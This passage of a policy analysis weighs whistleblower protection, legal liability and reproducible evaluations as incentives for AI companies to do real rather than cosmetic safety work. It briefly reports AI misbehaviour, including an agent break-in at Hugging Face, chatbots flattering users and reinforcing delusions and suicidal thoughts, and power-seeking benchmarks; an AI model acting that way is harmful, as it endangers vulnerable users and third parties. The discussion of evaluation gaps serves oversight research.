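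A covered employee who sues must first show that their disclosure contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same anyway, according to the text of the law published by FindLaw. This helps employees a lot, because the company holds most of the evidence about its own motives. A court can also order the company to stop the retaliation while the case continues, and the order stays in force during an appeal. The fine is much weaker, at no more than $10,000 per violation. LawAI expects successful employees to receive damages as well, but Luskin objects that SB 53 does not explicitly grant a right to back pay or compensation, and predicts expensive arguments about it.

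Large developers must also let covered employees report dangers anonymously inside the company. They must send the employee monthly updates and show the reports to their officers and directors every quarter, leaving out any director whom a report accuses. But LawAI warns that a company could often work out who wrote a report, since few people may know the facts in it, and SB 53 doesn't explicitly forbid the company from trying.

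Critics say late changes gutted these protections. Early drafts covered contractors, board members and every employee. Amendments made between 2 and 5 September 2025 limited the new protection to covered employees and raised the level of danger they had to report to qualify. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the compromise to the Public Press. He said that more people might use the protection unfairly if too many qualified, and that companies had a legitimate interest in guarding trade secrets.

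SB 53 protects covered employees who warn of a catastrophe in advance, although the Public Press's comparison of industries lists warnings before harm as unprotected. These employees need only "reasonable cause to believe" that the catastrophe would happen, not proof. California's older whistleblower law also protects any employee, covered or not, who reports a breach of SB 53 to a government agency. Contractors have neither protection, which is a serious gap because AI companies often hire them to attack and evaluate models.

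Few disclosures under SB 53 will reach customers. The law does not explicitly protect an employee who goes to the press, even about an imminent danger, and it exempts covered employees' reports from public records requests. LawAI also notes that the attorney general has no clear mandate to act on a danger that breaks no law. The official who receives a report may therefore be unable to publish it or do much about it.

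In Europe, people who work with AI providers can report anonymously to the European AI Office in any official EU language. eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* says the office confirms receipt within seven working days and normally tells the whistleblower within three months what it has done. Reports about the AI Act have been legally protected against retaliation only since 2 August 2026. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act* notes that some related reports, such as those about product safety or privacy, were already protected.

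The EU's whistleblower rules also mainly cover reports of lawbreaking. They fit AI better than most such laws because the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, so failing to do so is itself a breach. The EU directive also protects people who go public if the authorities fail to act in time or the danger to the public is imminent. But an engineer in San Francisco would probably find it hard to enforce European protections against an American employer. The EU's AI Office may also struggle to investigate the reports it receives, since its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

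The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect disclosures without requiring a minimum number of deaths or dollar amount of damage. It would also stop companies from using employment contracts to force whistleblower disputes into arbitration, where the public would never hear of them. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same rules as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues say the amendment adds contractors, but Luskin reads the original bill as already covering them. Congress could also weaken existing protections. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft that would override state AI laws for three years. If the override included SB 53's whistleblower protections, federal protections would have to replace them.

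Employees of listed companies may have another route. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects them if they report fraud against shareholders, and its remedies include reinstatement and back pay with interest. If a company has told investors that it tests every model before release, an engineer who knows that it doesn't may be able to report it for deceiving investors, and would not have to show that anybody was in danger.

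### Evidence from corporate fraud

No one has measured how whistleblower protection affects AI companies, and most of the relevant research is about accounting fraud. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) traced how 216 alleged frauds at large US companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. Employees made about 17 percent of the detections, auditors 10 percent, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the main financial regulator, 7 percent. In 82 percent of the cases where the employee was named, they were fired, resigned under pressure or lost important duties. The study can't show how many frauds employees knew about but didn't report.

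Financial rewards seemed to encourage employees to expose fraud. Under the False Claims Act, people who expose fraud against the US government can receive part of what it recovers, and the Act covers much of health care because the government pays so many of the bills. Employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in health care and 14 percent elsewhere. Rewards may not explain the whole difference, because health care differs from other industries in many ways. If rewards did explain all of it, and also tripled v in AI from 0.1 to 0.3, the left side would rise from $24 million to $72 million, still slightly less than the extra cost of real work.

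*Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (Berger and Lee, 2022) has a better comparison group. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 offered whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties in securities cases where these exceeded $1 million. Some companies already faced similar rewards under state laws because state pension funds held their shares, so the new law changed less for them. Relative to these companies, the likelihood of accounting fraud at the others fell by between a tenth and a quarter. The Act also strengthened protection against retaliation, so the rewards may not explain the whole drop.

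Protecting whistleblowers can work without rewarding them. Wilde (2017) studied companies whose employees had complained to the US government of retaliation for whistleblowing. For at least two years afterwards, these companies misreported their accounts less than similar companies did. Some might have improved anyway, since employees tend to complain when things are at their worst. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) looked at fear of dismissal more directly and found that employees filed more workplace safety complaints when more generous state unemployment benefits reduced the cost of losing a job.

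Rewards modeled on Dodd-Frank's would be of little use under SB 53 as it stands. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, so even a 30 percent share would be at most $300,000. For that share to match the equity Kokotajlo put at risk, the penalty would have to be almost $7 million.

Internal channels may prevent some problems from getting that far. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed more than a million employee reports made through one provider's system at roughly 1,000 US companies. Companies whose use of the system was one standard deviation higher faced 6.9 percent fewer material lawsuits over the next three years and paid 20.4 percent less in settlements. The reports may not have caused the difference, since well-run companies may both encourage more reports and get sued less. Still, the result suggests that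 a large number of internal reports is a poor reason to distrust a company.

An internal reporting channel can improve safety work when managers want to know what is wrong, but it does little to expose managers who deliberately chose cosmetic work, because they already know about the problem.

### What staff can get wrong

Nobody can settle a dispute over a model's safety the way investigators of accounting fraud check an employee's claim, by comparing it with invoices and bank records. Employees also see only part of a large company, so an engineer may know that their own team skipped a test but not that another team ran a better one.

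If such mistakes raised the chance of flagging a safe system from 20 to 50 percent, the left side would fall from $96 million to $48 million, even with v at 0.4. Better rewards need not add to these mistakes by attracting weak claims. Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) found that when financial incentives were stronger, employees brought more lawsuits under the False Claims Act, the government joined a larger share of them, and more ended in settlements. The government examines those claims before deciding whether to join, but a warning on social media gets no such examination. This is a good reason to protect disclosures to a qualified outside evaluator as well as to the attorney general, who may have nobody able to assess them.

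Employees who own shares in the company have a reason to stay quiet. A disclosure could lower the value of their shares, but the risk of the company cancelling them may matter more. If news of misconduct lowered a company's value by 2.3 percent, as in the British cases that involved customers or investors, someone with $2 million in shares would lose $46,000. If the company could cancel the shares, they could lose all $2 million. A law that stopped companies from taking back vested equity would therefore remove most of this pressure without asking anyone to give up their shares. SB 53 forbids contracts that prevent protected disclosures, but it doesn't mention equity.

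Staff are most reliable when they report what the company did and leave others to judge whether the model is safe. If employees exposed 80 percent of companies that had skipped real precautions and wrongly accused 20 percent of those that had taken them, the quality gain would drop out of the inequality, as it does for an auditor who inspects the work directly. The left side would be $240 million with v at 0.4 but $60 million with v at 0.1, so even witnesses this accurate could not make real safety work profitable if most of them were afraid to speak.

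## Legal liability

When someone sues an AI company, an engineer who is too frightened to warn the public may have to testify under oath. A court can also order the company to hand over emails and test results that it would never show a customer. Some suits demand damages for harm that an AI system caused, regardless of what the company said about it. Others accuse the company of making false statements about safety to customers, investors or regulators. A suit over false statements can succeed before the system has hurt anyone, so it can punish cosmetic safety work more directly.

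### Damages for harm

Damages add a term to the inequality. Suppose an unsafe system causes serious harm with probability p and a safe one with the smaller probability s, and the company then pays damages D. Real safety work now pays better than cosmetic work only if

**v(a − b)(t − f)L + (a − b)(p − s)D > K**

If p is 0.05, s is 0.01 and D is $5 billion, a company that does cosmetic work expects to pay $190 million in damages, and one that does real work expects to pay $110 million. Real work therefore saves $80 million in damages, on top of the $40 million it saves through public flags in the base case. The total saving of $120 million is more than the extra $80 million that real work costs.

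The new term leaves out v and the test separation, because serious harm can expose a fault that no auditor looked for. It still includes the quality gain. If real work made a system only 20 percentage points more likely to be safe, instead of 40, both terms would halve and their total, $60 million, would be too little.

A company that makes no safety claims can also owe damages. Its system is no safer than one built with cosmetic work, so it too would expect to pay $190 million in damages. In the base case, a company preferred silence to either kind of safety work unless a reputation for safety was worth more than $140 million. With damages included, real work is more profitable than silence once that reputation is worth more than $100 million.

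The extra term matters most for dangers to strangers, which seem to cost companies little or no reputation.

### Why companies may pay too little

If only one suit in four succeeds, damages add $20 million instead of $80 million, and the total of $60 million is too small for real work to break even. At least half of the suits would have to succeed.

Many suits could fail because the person suing must usually prove that the system caused the harm. That should be fairly easy when an agent breaks into a company's network and leaves logs. It would be much harder if a terrorist asked a model for advice but also read textbooks. The family of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, blames ChatGPT, and OpenAI denies that its product was responsible, according to Fortune (2026). AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* quotes OpenAI's reply that ChatGPT directed him to crisis lines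 and other help more than 100 times. Even if a jury found the chatbot badly designed, it would still have to decide whether a better design would have saved him.

In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan distinguish injurers who never come to court from injurers who cannot pay. If one suit in four succeeded, Becker's remedy of a heavier penalty would raise the damages for a $5 billion harm to $20 billion, which a company with only $5 billion could not pay.

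Shavell (1986) argued in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that injurers who cannot pay in full take too little care, because they ignore any harm beyond what their assets can cover. Suppose a catastrophe would do $1 trillion of damage, and its probability is 0.1 percent for an unsafe system and 0.02 percent for a safe one. Real safety work prevents $320 million of expected harm, four times its extra cost. But if the company can pay only $50 billion, the work saves it only $16 million in expected damages. A company can make the problem worse by putting its riskiest work in a subsidiary with few assets.

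Delay also makes damages a weaker deterrent. Seven years after the second 737 MAX crash, a federal judge in Illinois was still deciding which claims investors could pursue in *College Retirement Equities Fund v. The Boeing Company* (2026). Managers who discount future costs by 10 percent a year would treat $5 billion due in seven years as about $2.6 billion today. That would cut the damages term to $41 million, and real work would barely pay. The managers who chose cosmetic work may also have left by then.

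Insurance can weaken or preserve the incentive to do real safety work. If a policy covers $4 billion of the $5 billion and every developer pays the same premium, real work saves the company only $16 million in damages. If the insurer can tell real work from cosmetic work and sets premiums accordingly, the company gets the rest of the saving through a lower premium. But the insurer then faces the same measurement problem as an auditor. Insurers' capacity is also limited. Anthropic warned in its prospectus, quoted by Nolan, that a catastrophe might be too large for "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" to cover.

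### Negligence, strict liability and paperwork

Under a negligence rule, a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability it pays even if it was careful, though in American product cases the person suing must usually show that the product was defective. The table applies both rules to the same example.

| Rule | Expected damages, cosmetic work ($ million) | Expected damages, real work ($ million) | Left side, with the base-case $40 million |
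|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, every suit succeeds | 190 | 110 | 120 |
| Strict liability, one suit in four succeeds | 47.5 | 27.5 | 60 |
| Negligence, court always recognises real work | 190 | 0 | 230 |
| Negligence, court finds one company in ten careless, whichever work it did | 19 | 11 | 48 |

If courts never made mistakes, negligence would be the stronger rule, because a company that did real safety work would owe no damages. Real work would then be worth its cost to any company able to pay about $1.05 billion in damages, compared with $2.5 billion under strict liability. *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, a later refinement of Shavell's analysis, agrees that negligence can produce more care when care takes effort, as Shavell assumed, but finds the opposite when care costs money. AI safety work costs a lot of money, so these figures may overstate the advantage of negligence.

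The bigger difficulty is that a court would have to recognise real work. A judge who cannot assess a company's methods may look for visible signs of care, such as a published safety framework, a review committee and extensive test results, all of which cosmetic work can supply. A company that spends heavily on documentation might even look more careful than one that spends the money on research. If courts found carelessness in 20 percent of companies that did cosmetic work and 40 percent of those that did real work, damages would reduce the left side from $40 million to $34 million.

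American courts have made a similar mistake with job discrimination. *When organizations rule* (Edelman and colleagues, 2011) examined a random sample of 1,024 federal opinions from 1965 to 1999 for judicial deference, in which a judge treats the presence of an anti-discrimination policy or grievance procedure as evidence of compliance without seriously asking whether it works. Deference became more common over time. It was most likely when the people suing had little clout and when the judge had to rule on something about the organisation that nobody could observe directly. The quality of AI safety work is also hard to observe directly.

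A follow-up, *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, found that employers were much more likely to win when judges relied on such procedures uncritically. This doesn't prove that the procedures changed the verdicts, since a judge who already favoured the employer might have cited them to justify the verdict. Some of the employers may also have treated their staff fairly. But an AI company's lawyers could reasonably conclude that a visible procedure is worth having, whether or not it reduces risk.

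Strict liability removes most of the legal value of paperwork. It also makes careful companies pay for accidents they could not have prevented, and it may drive small developers out of the market. The original developer of an open-weight model might have to pay for harm caused by a stranger's changes.

### The chatbot suits

The most developed suits against AI companies concern conversations with chatbots, not break-ins or weapons. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google after the death of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to a Character.AI chatbot. The judge let most of the claims proceed and rejected the argument that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

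Garcia had argued for strict liability. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed the case after the two sides agreed to settle, so no jury ruled on that argument. A settlement can cost a company a lot, but it may keep internal documents private. Character.AI had meanwhile banned minors, which suggests a lawsuit can influence a product before any verdict, although other pressures may have contributed.

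OpenAI faces a larger group of cases. In February 2026 a California court decided to handle 12 of them together, according to the National Law Review. The plaintiffs say that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and suicidal thoughts, and that OpenAI rushed it out without testing how its tendency to flatter and agree with users would affect them. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) says the plaintiffs rely on familiar doctrines, including negligence and strict product liability. The Raine family, for instance, argues that ChatGPT was a defective product because it was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect.

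Liability can cover harm to people who never used the product and so could not have protected themselves by choosing a safer one. In one case listed in the court's order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), First County Bank sued on behalf of the estate of a woman whose son killed her, alleging that ChatGPT had fed his paranoid beliefs about her.

These cases may encourage companies to test for harm to vulnerable users, since there are many such users and the injuries recur. They give companies less reason to guard against rare catastrophes. A company could respond rationally to all of these cases and still neglect a danger that has not yet hurt anyone.

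### Bills that would widen or narrow liability

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue under federal law. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a broader bipartisan push for civil and criminal liability when people misuse advanced models. The senators argued that liability would give companies more reason to prevent attacks by rogue agents. Their proposal would cover users as well as makers, so a court would often have to divide the blame between them, and each could point to the other's poor precautions.

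Other proposals offer a safe harbour, which shields a company from some liability if it meets set conditions. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would protect developers from many lawsuits over errors when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their tools, provided the developers publish certain technical documents. California's SB 813, from the same year, originally proposed a defence for developers whose models had a certificate from an approved private body.

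Supporters of safe harbours rightly point out that a developer that cannot predict what a jury will call reasonable may withhold a useful product or spend money on defensive paperwork. Clear conditions would reduce this uncertainty, and they could reward real safety work if they were hard to meet with cosmetic work. But a condition such as publishing a document is easy to meet. If companies doing cosmetic work qualify along with those doing real work, the damages term falls to zero and real work loses the $80 million advantage that damages gave it. A stricter condition, such as requiring the company's monitors to pass an independent test with planted misconduct, would preserve more of the incentive.

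Europe has gone further towards strict liability. A revised EU directive treats software, including AI, as a product if it reaches the market after 9 December 2026. A court can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the company refuses. It can also ease the burden of proof where technical complexity makes causation excessively difficult to prove, which is one of the main reasons an injured person might lose. The directive covers harms such as injury, property damage and lost data, so nobody can use it to bring a claim over a danger that has not yet caused harm.

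### Suing over what a company said

In a suit over false statements, a court compares what a company said with its records. If the company says that an independent team approves every release, the court can check whether that happened without deciding whether the model was safe. The quality gain then no longer matters, as when an auditor inspects the safety work directly.

Suppose a company that does cosmetic safety work has a 10 percent chance of having to pay $1 billion over a false safety claim, while a company that does real work has a 2 percent chance because courts make mistakes. Real work then lowers the expected payment by $80 million. If the payment were $1 million instead, real work would lower the expected payment by only $80,000.

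SB 53's maximum penalty is of that smaller size. The law forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and it also forbids large developers to misstate whether they follow their own frameworks. It excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the law's approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while government bodies check the companies' claims. Because the fine is so small, most of the deterrent has to come from the damage to a company's reputation when the state proves a claim false.

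Ordinary consumer law may be more powerful, because states can often seek a fine for each violation and a company may make the same statement to millions of people. The eight states that sued OpenAI in October filed separate cases in their own courts. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) write in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that, with an earlier case from Florida, judges in nine states may now consider many of the same claims.

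The states in effect accuse OpenAI of cosmetic safety work. They allege that it built a façade of safety out of its nonprofit status, a broken promise to devote more computing power to safety research, and an age rating of 12 or 13 and over for its app. They also cite whistleblowers and OpenAI's admissions about the Hugging Face break-in. Iowa added a separate claim over the testing of autonomous agents. The broken promise may be the easiest to prove, since there are records of how computing power is used. It is harder to disprove the claim that a product is "trustworthy and reliable", which the states say OpenAI made.

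Federal agencies have mostly pursued companies for cruder claims. In 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid the Securities and Exchange Commission a combined $400,000 for overstating their use of AI. The same year, the Federal Trade Commission accused Evolv, which sells AI security scanners to schools, of exaggerating how well they detected weapons. The settlement let some schools cancel their contracts. Claims about the risk of losing control of a model can't be tested as simply as claims about a scanner, which an investigator can check by carrying a knife through it.

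Companies can also argue that the law shields them from liability for what others did. Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now* reports that a judge dismissed a claim that Google falsely advertised its app store as safe. The judge relied on Section 230, a US law that protects online platforms from many claims over other people's content, but allowed the plaintiffs to amend their complaint. That defence may be harder for an AI company to use, because its own model generates the output.

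### Vague promises are safer in court

American courts generally treat vague praise as "puffery", meaning talk too general for a reasonable investor to rely on. According to the law firm A&O Shearman, a court ruled in a 2024 case on Boeing that the statement "safety is a core value for us" was puffery. The court let investors pursue some of their other claims.

The later Boeing case shows how hard it can be for investors to win when they challenge many statements. They challenged 341 statements about the crashes and Boeing's efforts to return the aircraft to service. The judge granted most of Boeing's request to dismiss the claims, according to A&O Shearman's *Northern District of Illinois Narrows Securities Fraud Class Action* (2026). An earlier decision had rejected many of the challenges because the investors had not adequately explained why the statements were false.

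Specific statements about safety carry more legal risk than general ones. Shearman's *Southern District Of New York Pares Claims In Putative Class Action* describes a suit against a mining company. The court rejected claims based on the company's general statements, made before a fire, about its commitment to safety. But it let investors pursue claims that the company had described high gas levels and a plan to reopen its most profitable mine without disclosing that a fire was probably burning there. Once the company chose to describe conditions in the mine, it had to tell "the whole truth" about them.

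An AI company's lawyers would probably prefer "we take safety seriously" to "we tested this model for 200 hours and fixed every serious fault". The first statement is nearly useless to a customer trying to tell real work from cosmetic work. A rule against false claims may therefore make specific claims more reliable but also rarer. A law that requires companies to state certain facts, such as who can overrule the safety team, would prevent them from making only vague claims.

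### What Anthropic's share offering adds

Selling shares to the public creates a stricter duty. Section 11 of the Securities Act (*Civil liabilities on account of false registration statement*) lets buyers sue if the document registering the shares misstated a material fact or left out one needed to keep it from being misleading. They can sue the directors and everyone who signed it. They generally don't have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them or that they read the document. Directors can defend themselves by showing that they investigated properly, but the company has few defences.

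On 18 November, Anthropic (2026) priced 980 million shares at $83 each, or about $81 billion. If a false statement about safety in its registration document caused a 10 percent loss on those shares, damages could be around $8 billion. If a company that did cosmetic work were just one percentage point more likely to owe that sum than one that did real work, its expected damages would be about $81 million higher, slightly more than the extra cost of real work.

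That calculation assumes the document makes false claims that matter to investors. Anthropic's filing contains many warnings, including that its safeguards "are incomplete" and "have been and may in the future again be circumvented", according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). An investor could hardly complain later that the company had promised perfect safety. Acknowledging past failures also helps Anthropic legally, because an appeals court ruled in a 2021 case against Google's parent company that describing a risk as merely possible can be misleading after it has already happened.

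Opinions are harder to challenge than statements of fact. A company may say that dangerous misalignment is "very unlikely" and sincerely believe it. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that a sincere opinion in a registration document can still mislead if the document omits important facts about the basis for that opinion. An investor may therefore have a case if a company reached its view without running an obvious test, but the investor would first need to discover that the company hadn't run it.

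Section 11 applies to what a registration statement said when it took effect. Investors who sue over later announcements must usually rely on the general rule against securities fraud, which requires them to show that the company deceived them knowingly or recklessly. This rule is much less useful against managers who believed their own misleading claims.

### When a company avoids looking

Internal tests and incident reports help a company find faults, but they can also help its opponents in court. Suppose a company suspects that its system has a 5 percent chance of causing $5 billion of harm. If it doesn't investigate, a suit over the harm would have a one in four chance of success, so expected damages would be $62.5 million. If it investigates, its records would raise the chance of a successful suit to three in four. Investigating would still be worthwhile if a repair cut the chance of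 harm to 1 percent, because expected damages would fall to $37.5 million. But if the best available repair cut the chance of harm only to 4 percent, expected damages would rise to $150 million, and a company that cared only about profit would choose not to investigate.

When a company avoids looking for problems, it also weakens the other outside checks. Auditors have fewer records to read, employees have less to report, and nobody discovers incidents that the company should have disclosed. Even a company that does look may discuss what it finds by phone instead of email, or have a lawyer supervise the tests so that it can claim confidentiality.

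Companies that warn publicly about the dangers of AI run a similar risk. In November 2026 four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) seeks court orders against the companies and cites their own warnings as evidence. It quotes Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly", a Google DeepMind paper on the dangers of advanced AI, and the passage about insurance in Anthropic's prospectus. A warning that protects Anthropic against investors can therefore help people who want a court to restrain it. The groups might reasonably answer that describing a danger honestly should not be enough to free a company from responsibility for it.

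Lawmakers could keep internal safety tests out of court altogether. Engineers could then write more freely, but injured people would lose some of their best evidence, and companies would have a reason to label every embarrassing document a safety test. Since 2005, US law has offered a narrower protection that covers analyses hospitals prepare for outside patient safety organisations, but not the patient's original medical records.

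As another compromise, an AI law could bar a company's incident report and later fixes as evidence in damages suits, while leaving its logs open to the court. This would combine two existing rules for accidents. People who sue over an American plane crash cannot use the National Transportation Safety Board's report on its cause as evidence for damages, but they can use the underlying facts. Federal courts also generally refuse to treat a repair made after an accident as proof that the company was careless.

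Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, gives a defence to a company that discovers its own violation through adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. This rewards the company for finding a problem it might have preferred not to find. The defence also covers violations found through an internal review, if the company substantially follows a recognised risk framework. That provision could bring back the problem of paper compliance, because a judge must decide whether the company really followed the framework.

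A duty to test and keep records would make ignorance expensive, because if required records were missing, the court could assume that they would have helped the injured person. But the company would have to store huge numbers of transcripts, some containing private conversations. Strict liability would also help, because a company would pay whether or not it knew of the fault. In the earlier example, if three in four suits succeeded even without internal records, not investigating would cost $187.5 million. Even the weak repair would then be worth making if it cost less than $37.5 million.

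Excluding the incident report but not the logs seems the best of these compromises, though it would be expensive for the people who sue. After the Hugging Face break-in, even outside experts needed AI agents to get through the transcripts. An injured person would have to pay for a similar analysis even if the company's own investigators had already found the cause.

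## Evaluations that others can repeat

Outside researchers can test a model on the day a company releases it, whereas most lawsuits over harm begin after someone has been hurt. If the researchers publish their method, others can repeat the test. None of them needs a contract with the developer, so the developer cannot edit the results.

In the inequality, such tests mainly raise v, the chance that a check takes place and its result gets out. If v rises from 0.25 to 0.8 and the other base-case values stay the same, the left side becomes

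**0.8 × 0.4 × 0.4 × $1,000 million = $128 million**

Real safety work would now easily pay for the extra $80 million it costs over cosmetic work. Staying silent would also protect a company less, because outsiders can test a model even if its maker has promised nothing. If each flag cost a silent company the full $1 billion, it would expect to lose $384 million. A company that did real work would expect to lose $356 million, including the $100 million it spent on the work. Real work would then be the better choice even if a reputation for safety were worth nothing, though a silent company would probably lose less than $1 billion from each flag.

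### What a second tester needs

If a company reports that its model refused 94 percent of the harmful requests in a test, an outsider needs the same model to check that figure. Companies can change a model without changing its name, so the report has to give the exact version and the safeguards that were running, and the company has to keep that version available.

The outsider also needs the requests, or a random sample of them, since a sample the company picked might leave out the hard ones. They need the instructions the model received with each request and any tools it could use, such as a web browser. They need the scoring rules, because one scorer may count a vague half-answer as a refusal and another may not. If the outsider's result differs from the company's, they can use logs of every answer to help work out whether the model's behavior or the scoring changed. Much of this is on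 the checklist that McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons.

Small differences in method can change an evaluation's conclusion. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes a virology test on which two OpenAI models, o1 and the newer o3, both scored 59 percent when they had to pick one correct answer. When the test's designers required them to find every correct answer, o1 scored 35 percent and o3 scored 44 percent. OpenAI's report made o3 look no more capable than o1, though the designers published their recommended method only after the report came out.

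A tester also needs enough requests to keep the margin of error small. With only 100, a measured refusal rate of 94 percent could, by chance, reflect a true rate anywhere from about 89 to 99 percent, so a second tester who found 90 percent would not contradict the company. With 1,600 requests, the range narrows to about 93 to 95 percent.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, showed how much chance can affect a model's rank. They entered two identical copies of a model in Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks chatbots by asking visitors which of two anonymous answers they prefer. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069. That difference was within the margin of error, but four other models ranked between the copies.

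### Rerunning a test and confirming a finding

Rerunning the same test on the same model can show whether a company reported its score accurately, but not whether the test measures safety.

R-Judge is a benchmark that gives a model 571 records of what AI agents did and asks which were unsafe. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, worked out what would happen if a model called every record unsafe. The benchmark's main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. This model would catch all of them, and 52.7 percent of its warnings would be correct, so its score would be

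**F1 = 2 × 1 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527) = 0.69**

The score of 0.69 beats five of the 21 real models in the study, all of which could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree. Other laboratories could rerun the test and get the same score.

To confirm a finding, researchers have to change something, such as the questions, the scoring or the set of models. Wang and colleagues retested one of their own results on more models. Among their first seven models, those better at recognising harmless records seemed worse at avoiding harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64. Among 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

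Both kinds of repetition reduce the need to trust any one auditor. If an auditor reports a false score to please a client, the next person who runs the test could expose it, much as the engineering colleges exposed lenient pollution auditors in Gujarat. If an honest auditor picked a poor test, rerunning it would not reveal the mistake, but running a different test could.

### What developers leave out

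Most published results lack the details needed to rerun them. For *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. They found that 96.5 percent of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure lacked at least one basic setting, such as how long the model's answers could be. In the 180 cases where both the developer and an outsider had tested the same model on the same benchmark, the developers reported none of the basic settings and the outsiders reported an average of 16.6 percent.

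Independent confirmation was also rare, with only one party having published a result for 98.2 percent of model-benchmark pairs. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5 percent threshold. Some of those differences could be due to chance, which the threshold does not account for. Outsiders reported on safety benchmarks more often than on agent benchmarks, which is encouraging for tests of harmful answers but less so for dangers like the Hugging Face break-in.

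Reed and colleagues checked each test of chemical or biological ability in three safety reports from spring 2025 against the STREAM standard. The reports were among the most detailed available at the time, but even the best-documented test in OpenAI's o3 report met only 11 of 20 applicable criteria, at least in part. The best in Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 report met 11 of 23, and the best in Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro report met 5 of 19. None of the reports included an example question or stated what result would have proved the company's conclusion wrong.

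Individual companies may have improved since then, but the industry as a whole appears to have become less open. *Frontier Lag* (2026) reports that the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much developers disclose, fell from 58 to 40 between its last two releases. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) criticizes the fact that the claims with the greatest consequences are often the hardest to reproduce. For example, a company may say that an outside team found its model gave no dangerous help with weapons, but not say how the team tested the model or how much help would have counted as dangerous.

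Even a score that anyone can reproduce needs an argument connecting it to safety. The forum post *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* criticizes companies for usually omitting that argument. Their models often do well on tests of dangerous knowledge, and the companies don't explain why these results should be reassuring.

### Safety scores that rise with ability

Ren and colleagues measured how closely scores on safety benchmarks follow general ability. They combined the scores of 26 chat models on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning into one ability score, chosen to capture as much of the variation between models as possible. They compared the models' order on that score with their order on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100 percent means the two orders are identical, and a negative correlation means that more capable models tended to score as less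 safe.

| Benchmark | What it covers | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinions | −66.8% |

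For comparison, scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at 81.5 percent. The top three benchmarks therefore add little to what an ordinary ability test shows. The bottom two don't reward greater ability in this way, though Ren and colleagues caution that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good.

Google DeepMind presented one part of the bias benchmark BBQ as a safety metric, even though BBQ's designers had included that part as a comparison, not as a measure of bias. Scores on it have a 76.8 percent correlation with ability.

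Later studies found similar problems in newer benchmarks, including those for agents. Wang and colleagues ranked the same 18 models, all released in 2024 or 2025, on three agent-safety benchmarks and got a different order on each. A small model, Llama-3.1-8B, came first on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. But on R-Judge it recognised only 4 percent of the harmless records as harmless, the worst result of any model. Its AgentHarm score may partly reflect incompetence, because an agent that attempts a harmful task and fails also looks safe.

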